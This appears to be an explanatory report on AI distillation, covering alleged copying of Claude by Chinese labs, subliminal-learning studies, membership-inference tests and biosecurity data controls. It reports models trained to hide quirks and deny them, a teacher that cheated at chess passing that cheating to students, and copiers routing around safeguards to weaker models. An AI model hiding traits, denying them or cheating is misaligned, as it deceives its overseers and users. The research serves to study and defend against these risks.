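| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
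| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The campaigns mostly targeted programming, reasoning and long tasks that use software tools. Anthropic attributes them to the companies with high confidence, but much of its evidence comes from its own account records, which outsiders cannot check. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, and Google documented similar attempts on its Gemini models.

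The US government made the same accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, names StepFun and five of the companies in the table. The three agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They recommend, but do not require, that US developers detect unusual use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with cloud providers.

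China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects that these companies had no permission, which is also what would matter to the institute.

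The September report describes a second breach of purpose. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had fed their own users' conversations into Claude and kept the answers as training data. Some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company documents. People who had entered this information to get help with a task did not know that it was being sent to another company's model and used to produce training data for the next version of the one they thought they were using.

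### Traits that the data do not mention

The developer could try to contain distillation by filtering the vaccine model's answers, so that nothing about viruses reaches people who lack approval. Research on subliminal learning casts doubt on how much a filter can guarantee. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these data came to prefer owls too. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that the effect also appeared with code and written reasoning.

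A model with two weights shows how this can happen. In the base model, both weights are 0. Fine-tuning gives the teacher weights of 1 and 2, and the second weight alone decides how often a model names the owl as its favourite animal. On a question unrelated to owls, a model's answer is the sum of its weights, so the teacher answers 3 and the base model answers 0. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small training step towards the teacher's answer, with a step size of 0.1, adds 0.3 to each weight. Training on the unrelated question has therefore moved the student's second weight closer to the teacher's.

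For this model, the student's movement M and the teacher's difference from the base model, T, obey a simple rule:

M · T = step size × (difference between the two answers)²

In the example, 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, which equals 0.1 × 3². The right-hand side cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the question is. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single, sufficiently small step. The proof requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher, because in a different model the second weight might have nothing to do with owls.

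### Whether abilities transfer too

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short instruction can produce, but the institute worries about an ability. In October 2026, *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, tested whether abilities transfer in the same way, always with a teacher and a student from the same base model.

The researchers wanted to use an ability that no model could already have, so they set up a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs well. This model, the teacher, then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 everyday requests. The researchers removed every output that contained digits or any of the task's words, and trained a student model on the rest.

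Each model's score was the share of the variation in the correct outputs that its predictions explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38. The best straight-line formula fitted to the real examples scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the network's behaviour that such a formula can't capture. It did so only when trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next text fragments. A student trained on the text alone learned to reply with four numbers but scored 0.00. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

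An ability that the student already had in a weak form was easier to pass on. The base model counted letters in a list of words correctly 27.3% of the time. A student scored 44.1% after training on the text of 11,000 answers from a teacher that was good at counting, with everything about letters or spelling filtered out. A student trained on answers from an untrained teacher scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted training to one type of layer in both models, the student scored 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%.

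Conditional behaviour also transferred. A teacher with 9 billion weights learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on the teacher's number sequences, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with a man's name. In another test, a teacher with 27 billion weights cheated in a chess game. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

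None of these tasks resembles virology. Predicting a small random network is a much narrower skill than understanding how viruses behave, and the student always performed well below its teacher. But the experiments show that a student can still learn part of a skill after a filter has removed every mention of it from the data.

### Whether teacher and student need a common origin

Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the teacher and the student came from different base models. If that always held, a developer starting from its own base model could learn only what the teacher's answers openly show. Later findings conflict on whether it always holds.

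Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They had teacher models with a preference for some animal write number sequences, then trained student models on those sequences. They counted the runs in which a student became more likely to name the animal than any comparison student whose teacher had no such preference.

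| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

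Even the lowest rows contain many more successes than chance would produce. Tang and colleagues conclude that the effect doesn't require the models to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but most of it disappears without these similarities.

Transfer also weakens in larger models when the teacher and student have different base models. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 versions of Llama with 70 billion weights as teachers. Each had a secret quirk, such as a slight bias towards Russia's interests, and had learned to deny it. When asked directly, the teachers admitted the quirk in 22% of answers on average. Students built from the same base model admitted it in 65% at their peak, after training only on everyday chat. Most of that increase disappeared when the student was an 8-billion-weight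 Llama, though the different base model may not be the only reason, since this student was also much smaller. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found much weaker transfer between different models of 7 to 12 billion weights than within one model.

A common origin therefore seems to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. This makes the developer's own later models the greater concern for the institute, because they often start from the same base and the developer can use the probabilities. Publishing the weights would give everyone else both advantages. An outside customer's model that starts from a different base and trains only on text is much less likely to pick up hidden traits, although it can still learn whatever the answers state openly.

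### What a content filter can miss

Prasanna and colleagues tested filtering by having another model flag every training example in which a teacher showed its quirk, removing the flagged examples and training new students on the remaining text. The new students described their quirks about as often as before. One teacher's replies became increasingly cheerful over a conversation, a pattern that no single question and answer can show. Its students, which had trained only on single answers, still described this behaviour in over 80% of their replies to direct questions.

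Ordinary features of the text can carry the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred, so a reviewer looking for restricted content would find nothing to remove. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo.

General skill can also spread without any hidden signal. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. It explains that reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. The September report gives no design or figures for this research, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But the explanation is plausible and would apply to student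 models of any origin.

A filter would still be useful to the institute because it would probably keep out most of the specific facts in the corpus, such as an unpublished measurement. No experiment so far has shown a model learning such facts from unrelated text. But the corpus could still influence a model trained on answers that passed the filter.

### How well the defences work

Monitoring has produced more public evidence than any other method. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at one ability and for accounts that act together, then bans the accounts involved. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But the published cases are only those Anthropic detected, and it does not estimate how many it missed. The September report also covers more than ten times as many exchanges as the February report. Better detection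 may explain part of the increase, but the February bans did not end the copying.

Anthropic also found that SenseTime had trained on conversations it bought from data vendors, who had recorded other people's use of Claude. A company that buys conversations this way doesn't need a Claude account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct attacks.

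Query volume would be a poor warning sign for the vaccine model. The letter-counting experiment used 11,000 answers, less than a ten-thousandth of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. Twenty approved laboratories asking three questions each per working day would collect that many in about nine months of normal use. Limiting who has access seems more promising. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public.

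Developers can also limit what an interface returns, for example by withholding probabilities. This has some experimental support, since the random-network ability did not transfer without them, but letter counting transferred through text alone. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version. Anthropic expects this to make copied answers less useful for training but doesn't report by how much, and it acknowledges that some attempts to extract the full reasoning succeeded.

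Safeguards on a single subject can stop copying from one model but push the copier to others. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another company's product, which it judged to have weaker protection. The US agencies' idea of altering answers for suspected distillers is risky here because a vaccine researcher flagged by mistake might receive subtly wrong information about a virus.

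A fingerprint is a statistical pattern that the developer hides in its model's choice of words. It does not prevent copying, but it may later serve as evidence if a student model picks up the pattern. Xie and Hu mention such marks only as a way to recognise machine-written text and keep it out of training data. That is easier than tracing a student model that someone has since trained on other material.

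Other defences try to stop hidden traits from reaching the student. Liu and colleagues measure how far a student shifts towards a known trait during training and penalise any shift beyond a permitted range. In a 7-billion-weight model, this cut the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task. Prasanna and colleagues found that training on fewer examples, repeated more often, reduced the transfer of an animal preference while preserving gains in mathematics.

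STIFLE, the method of Egan and colleagues, does not require anyone to know the trait beforehand. The teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each. They then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same every time. Suppose four copies move by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 8, 8, 2 and 2 in the direction of a useful ability. The ability has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. But its variance is 9, while that of the trait is 0.01. Dividing average by variance gives 0.56 for the ability and 100 for the trait, which now stands out. The full method does this for all directions at once:

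û ∝ S⁻¹ × Δ̄

Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S describes how the changes vary between datasets, and û is the suspected direction of the trait. Exaggerating the change in that direction makes the trait visible, and removing it suppresses the trait. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the method recovered hidden animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance. But it always returns some direction, so a person has to check whether that direction corresponds to a trait.

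All three methods are designed to remove unwanted traits while keeping abilities, but the institute wants to remove an ability. STIFLE would probably preserve knowledge of virology as a useful skill. The methods also run during or after the student's training, so they depend on the student's developer, who may want the ability.

### Restrictions that follow the descendants

The institute could write into its agreement that its terms apply to every model that learns from the vaccine model. A simple rule would be that a model inherits the restrictions on its starting weights, on its training data, and on any model that wrote or graded those data. To apply it, each developer would need a record for every model that contains:

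- hashes of the finished weights and the starting weights
- a hash and the source of each training dataset
- for machine-written data, the model and version that wrote them
- any model whose scores or probabilities guided the training
- the terms attached to each of these

In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only supplied probabilities, but the preference still transferred. A record of who wrote the data would not have included the teacher.

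Within one company, software can keep much of this record automatically. Meta's labels already pass from a dataset to a model and then to any data a job writes using that model, and an enclave could sign the entry for a training run. Between companies, the record depends on honest reporting, and the companies in Anthropic's reports would be unlikely to have listed Claude as a parent. Even an honest developer can record the wrong parent. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. A customer that trained on those answers would have unknowingly listed Kimi instead of Claude.

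The parties would also have to decide where inheritance ends. If one answer from the vaccine model appears on a public website and enters the next web crawl, a strict rule would extend the institute's terms to every model trained on that crawl. Applying the terms only above a minimum amount of such output would avoid this, but nobody knows what minimum would be safe. When student models learned from probabilities, Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the full effect from a few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly. There is also little evidence on later generations, and Xie and Hu leave to future research whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

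A narrower clause is more realistic for the institute. The developer could promise not to use the vaccine model to write, select or grade training data for any other model, and could log every request its own staff and software send to the vaccine model. An auditor could compare that log with the developer's training records. The clause would cover the developer's own later models, where hidden transfer is likely to be strongest, but not a customer who saves the vaccine model's answers or anyone who buys them.

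## Testing a finished model for unapproved training data

The institute's agreement doesn't bind people who never signed it, and a dishonest developer can keep an unapproved training run out of its logs. If the institute suspects a particular model, it can still test that model for signs that it was trained on the corpus. The test may reveal unapproved training that every earlier safeguard missed, but the result is easy to misread.

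### How a membership test works

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it learns from, so the tester looks for records that the model predicts unusually well. Some text, such as a standard safety notice, is easy for any model. Better tests therefore compare the suspect model with a reference model that never trained on the record. For a record of n tokens:

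score = (1/n) × Σ (log p_S − log p_R)

Here p_S and p_R are the probabilities that the suspect model and the reference model give to each token.

To set a threshold, the tester scores records that the developer certainly didn't use and picks a value that only, say, 1% of them exceed. That 1% is the false positive rate, the share of unused records that the test flags. The true positive rate is the share of used records that it flags. A higher threshold lowers both rates.

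Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that a random record used in training scores higher than a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues objected that average measures don't show whether a test can identify any record with confidence, and recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate instead.

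### Why a 1% error rate can be too high

Suppose the institute tests 1,000 models, 10 of which were trained on the corpus. If the test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 8 of those 10 models and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the accusations are false. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 50 of the 990, and 86% of the accusations would be false.

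If π is the share of tested models that used the data, the share of accusations that are correct is:

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) makes the same point about individual records, most of which were never in the training data. The institute would do better to test fewer models and have a good reason for testing each one. If a former employee's report had already put the chance that one developer used the corpus at 50%, a positive result from the first test would raise it to about 99%.

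### Results on language models

Few tests on single records come near a true positive rate of 80%, and some early successes were due to a flawed comparison. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training records and articles from 2023 as unused ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple word-counting program identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false positive rate of 5%, without consulting the model. For a fairer comparison, the paper took both groups from the same shuffled training data, one from before a fixed point in training and the other from after it. It then tried six published tests on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none did significantly better than guessing.

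Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known membership inference tests (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Under normal training conditions, the test's AUC stayed below 0.7 for models of 10 million to 1 billion weights, and was 0.553 for the largest model. Half of the tested records were in the training data, but of the 1,000 records the test rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not.

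In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used an almost ideal reference model. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Their reference was the published model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. For documents that the model saw once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test found only 3.8% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score found 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%.

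Repetition makes a record much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues detected 6% of research papers after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although most of these levels had only about 100 pairs. Fine-tuning data also seems easier to detect than pretraining data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 and, on one dataset, a true positive rate of 19.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. These results are more encouraging for the institute because a developer would probably use a small specialist corpus for fine-tuning.

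### Testing the whole corpus

The institute mainly wants to know whether the developer used the corpus at all, so it can combine weak evidence from many records. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the inserted document in a pair scored higher than its unused partner by 0.71 standard deviations on average. Across n pairs, the average difference is therefore about 0.71 × √n standard errors above zero. For a false positive rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, it has to be about 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.48 standard errors above zero:

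n = (2.48 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

Thirteen pairs are enough. With a weaker reference, the published model from before this training stage, the test needed 87.

However, combining records doesn't remove a systematic bias. The inserted documents also made the model better at predicting research papers it had never seen. This raised the scores of unused papers by 0.042, whereas training on a paper added only another 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. For the same reason, a developer that had trained only on public virology papers could appear to have used the institute's records. To avoid this, the institute would have to hold back some records of the same kind as those it shares, ideally chosen at random.

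### Whether membership inference can prove anything

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a much better test could not settle an accusation. The accuser would need to know the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag the same model if the developer had trained it without the data. Measuring that rate would require training comparable models without the data, but outsiders rarely know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could seldom afford the computing.

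Accusers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues criticize each one. Documents written after the model's training differ in topic and style. Documents from just before and just after the data cut-off are more alike, but developers' stated cut-off dates can be inaccurate, and this comparison does not cover older material. An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but the final version is usually more polished.

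Publishing a text can also affect the rest of the training data. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about him. This is less of a problem for the institute because its corpus is unpublished, but its staff may have described some of the same results in journal articles.

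*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag records that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were. An accused developer could demonstrate this to a judge to discredit the auditor.

Several researchers have tried to repair the comparison. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to unused records that resemble the training records, much as a medical study adjusts for differences between patients. On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this correction removed most of the apparent success of a standard test on the datasets where the two groups had differed most. The correction requires the two groups to overlap, and it starts from records known to be training data. It can therefore show how well a test works on average,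 but not whether a developer used a disputed corpus.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) limits the share of false identifications, but needs a set of records confirmed not to have been used in training. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) generates artificial comparison texts because suitable real ones are rare. It found measurable differences between used and unused texts even when researchers had randomly split one author's blog posts into the two groups.

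The most direct answer to the objection is to train the missing model. Banaei and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on the original data in a different order, and it kept 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over guessing. If a developer disclosed its data and settings, voluntarily or under court order, an expert could train a comparison model without the disputed corpus. This would be affordable for many fine-tuned models but hardly for a frontier pretraining run. Without that disclosure, Zhang and colleagues' argument still seems right for data that the holder didn't prepare in advance.

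### Marks that the holder plants in advance

The institute can avoid the problem by making a random choice before it shares the corpus. Suppose it generates 1,000 meaningless strings of characters, picks one at random, adds it to the corpus and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures how well a suspect model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the corpus, the planted string is no more likely than any other to come first, so the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the holder picks from N strings and counts a place among the top k as a positive result:

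false positive rate ≤ k/N

This holds however the developer trained the model and whatever other data it used, because the institute was equally likely to have planted any of the strings, including those the model happens to favour. The institute therefore knows the false positive rate without training a comparison model, and can make it as low as it needs. With a million strings and k = 1, the chance of any false accusation among 990 innocent models is at most about 0.1%.

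The choice must be truly random, and nothing else in the training data may depend on it. A meaningless string meets the second condition well because nobody is likely to quote it. The institute should also publish a commitment to its choice beforehand, so it can prove it didn't pick the string after seeing the results.

A paraphrase can serve the same purpose without adding nonsense to the data. In STAMP, a method that Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, developed, a language model rewrites each document several times. The holder releases one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. It then compares the suspect model's perplexity on the two kinds:

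difference = perplexity of the released version − average perplexity of the private versions

If the differences are clearly below zero across many documents, the model has probably trained on the released versions. A language model must write all the versions, because models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human text, even when they haven't trained on that text.

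Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. They trained it further on 6.7 billion tokens, which included four sets of test questions, each less than 0.001% of the total. A model that had never seen the questions would produce results at least as strong with a probability between 7 in 10,000 and 7 in a million. STAMP raised no false alarms on models that weren't trained on the data. But it requires the suspect model's token probabilities, and rewriting can introduce errors. Authors who checked 40 rewritten abstracts wanted minor changes to 11 and major changes to one. The institute could probably accept such errors in reports, but not in measurements.

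STAMP also adds a watermark to each version to strengthen the signal. At each position in the text, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half, and the program writing the text slightly favours green words. A model that trains on the text picks up some of this preference. If a model without the preference chooses green words half the time, the chance that it chooses 65 or more green words in 100 independent choices is below 0.2%. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) found a related mark in a Pythia model with 410 million weights that had trained on marked papers, but not in models that hadn't.

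### How the marks survive

Developers usually remove duplicate text before training, which can remove a mark that depends on repetition. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed repeating a unique sequence many times across a copyright holder's documents, and acknowledged that removing repeated passages would weaken the method. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) varied the copies by changing 4 of every 100 tokens. Standard deduplication tools are very unlikely to remove these altered copies, and the AUC for detecting them in a model's training data fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

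Paraphrasing weakens a watermark more because it replaces the wording that carries it. According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), a student model clearly picked up a watermark from its teacher's text, but the watermark largely disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the text before training.

Whether a mark survives distillation depends on whether it was in the teacher's answers or only in its training data. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks in a teacher's answers reached a student with 3 billion weights. The institute's marks are in the corpus, so the teacher would have to reproduce them in its answers first. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that models memorise random-looking strings but rarely repeat them in the text they generate, so a string that works well on the vaccine model may leave no trace in its student.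 *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports better prospects for tracing training records through generated text alone, but also describes this as much harder than testing the model itself. In image models, *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) found that traces of single pictures vanished in the student. As a group, the student's pictures still resembled the teacher's training data more than they resembled a comparison set, but this test too needs a fair comparison set.

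### What a result justifies

A positive test for a mark that the institute chose at random is strong evidence that the marked text reached the model, but it doesn't show how. The developer may have copied the corpus deliberately, bought it from a vendor without knowing its source, or trained on a leaked copy. The result would justify demanding the training records, suspending further access and, if necessary, going to court. A positive membership test without planted marks justifies questions, but not an accusation. The evidence is much stronger if the model reproduces a long, unpublished laboratory record word for word, because this would almost never happen by chance.

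A negative result is weak evidence that nobody used the data. Suppose the institute thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a particular record, and the test finds 8.8% of used records and has a false positive rate of 1%. A negative result lowers the chance only to 48%. A sensitive test of the whole corpus would lower it further, but could still miss the use if the developer paraphrased the corpus or trained on the vaccine model's answers instead. Traces also fade as training continues. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early had lost at least 79% of their initial effect by the end of the stage. A negative result also applies only to the model the institute tested.

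A refusal to allow testing isn't in itself evidence of misuse. Most of these tests need token probabilities, which developers have good reason to withhold because they also help people distil the model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only text, but the test requires fine-tuning the suspect model, which not every provider allows. If the developer had agreed to testing in the contract, a refusal would be a breach, and the institute could reasonably withhold further data. A developer worried about secrecy could instead prove the scores of the model it has committed to on the test passages without revealing the weights, but the proof would not cover any model it kept hidden.

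## Controlled access to hazardous data for safety work

If a test shows that a stranger's model was trained on the virology corpus, the institute learns of the breach too late to prevent it. A news publisher in that position can sue for damages, but damages are little help if the data make it easier to create a dangerous virus. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want access controls on a small class of pathogen data, so that only approved scientists can train models on them. The case for such controls depends on how much these data determine what a model can do.

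### What models lose without viral data

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of two prominent ones left out viral data before publishing the weights. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences, and anything on a US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, from the training data of the open version of ESM3, a protein design model. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants.

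Both models did worse on related tasks. Compared with a version of ESM3 trained on all of EvolutionaryScale's data, the open model was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but little different on other proteins. Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University who worked on the exclusion, described Evo 2's results on viral tasks as effectively random. That may overstate what the exclusion achieved, since *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the released Evo 2 still held usable information about mutations and virulence, even without fine-tuning.

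Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a more controlled comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins, but by only 0.071 for those trained without them. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

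The exclusion therefore had more effect as the models grew, and it barely reduced performance elsewhere. But this effect is an average, and the results differed greatly between viruses. In the largest model, only retroviruses showed a clear drop on this test, and some families showed almost no drop.

### Putting the data back

Once a model's weights are public, anyone who has the data withheld from its training can fine-tune the model on that data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans. Its median perplexity on human viruses that were new to it fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which means that it predicted their genomes somewhat better. A control model, fine-tuned on viruses that infect only bacteria, reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

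Fine-tuning also restored some of the model's ability to recognise mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. The fine-tuned model's AUC was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for an existing specialised tool.

Maiwald and colleagues found a much fuller recovery in their protein models, where fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. These tests measure predictions about proteins, and no benchmark yet shows how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm. Still, the result weakens one argument for publishing weights. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the AI Security Institute, reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release.

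The $80 does not include the cost of finding suitable data, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. If the data were hard to get, undoing the filter would be hard too. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on the models or the data. When they excluded only some viral families, performance on the others changed little. They find this encouraging for data controls, because it suggests that a model needs data on a particular family to become good at it.

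### The Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL). Data are sorted by what a model could learn from them, with tighter controls as the risk rises. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Condition for access | Main controls |
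|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, such as a user account | Logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the range of species they infect | Accredited identity | The same, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
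| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use | The same, plus a trusted research environment, secure enclaves and decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance | The same, plus provenance records and facial recognition |

Purpose limitation in the strict sense begins at BDL-3, because from that level upwards someone has to approve the use itself. At the two levels below, the controls mostly establish who is using the data and how much they take, although providers would also log users' stated intentions.

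Some of these controls, such as hardware keys and download limits, are already ordinary security measures. Watermarking biological data is harder, because editing can erase a watermark and an attacker might plant one to incriminate someone else. Decoys are fake records with no legitimate use, so opening one triggers an alarm, but their designers have to make sure that honest researchers don't use them by accident.

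The restrictions would affect only a small share of biological data. Pannu, who helped write the proposal, thinks 99% in BDL-0 is "a pretty good guess", but she told The Cognitive Revolution that there are no figures behind it. She expects the top levels to affect a few dozen laboratories at most. As a rough check, proteins from human-infecting viruses made up 0.11% of the entries in the public protein database that Maiwald and colleagues used, and all viral proteins together with their close relatives made up 4.8%. The proposal would affect even less than these percentages suggest because it covers only newly created data.

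Academic biologists routinely publish their models and build on one another's, and Pannu considers controlling these models intractable. Functional data, which link a pathogen's genes to its behaviour, are easier to control because producing them is expensive and requires laboratories and expertise, so fewer places would need controls. If these data were secure, researchers could also publish general models with less worry about what others might add to them.

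Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The lead researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee would review that decision by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. They base the deadline and the right of appeal on experience with NIH, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge.

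News coverage has exaggerated support for the system. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article in *Science*, those researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal, made after a conference at Asilomar, to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. That appeal called for a system of data access control, but a much smaller group developed the five levels.

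### Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

For the two highest levels, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, the kind of facility in which NHS England kept Foresight. Many of these environments follow a framework called the Five Safes, which Bloomfield and colleagues adapt to hazardous biology:

- Safe people: the environment verifies each user's identity and institution, and may require security training.
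- Safe projects: users sign an agreement that ties the data to an approved project in the public interest.
- Safe data: the environment holds only what the project needs, and where possible it supplies numerical summaries instead of raw sequences.
- Safe settings: the work takes place on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet, and staff control which software users can install.
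- Safe outputs: reviewers check whatever leaves for private information, and also for dangerous sequences or instructions.

The second item is the purpose limit, and the other four make it harder to violate. A person still has to judge whether a project fits its approved purpose, which was the question in the Foresight dispute.

The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside the environment. Pannu argues that the controls on the data would achieve very little if a laboratory could train on BDL-4 data and then publish the model. Some less sensitive models could apparently leave, because the proposal mentions safety tests before a model's release and safeguards that its developer must accept.

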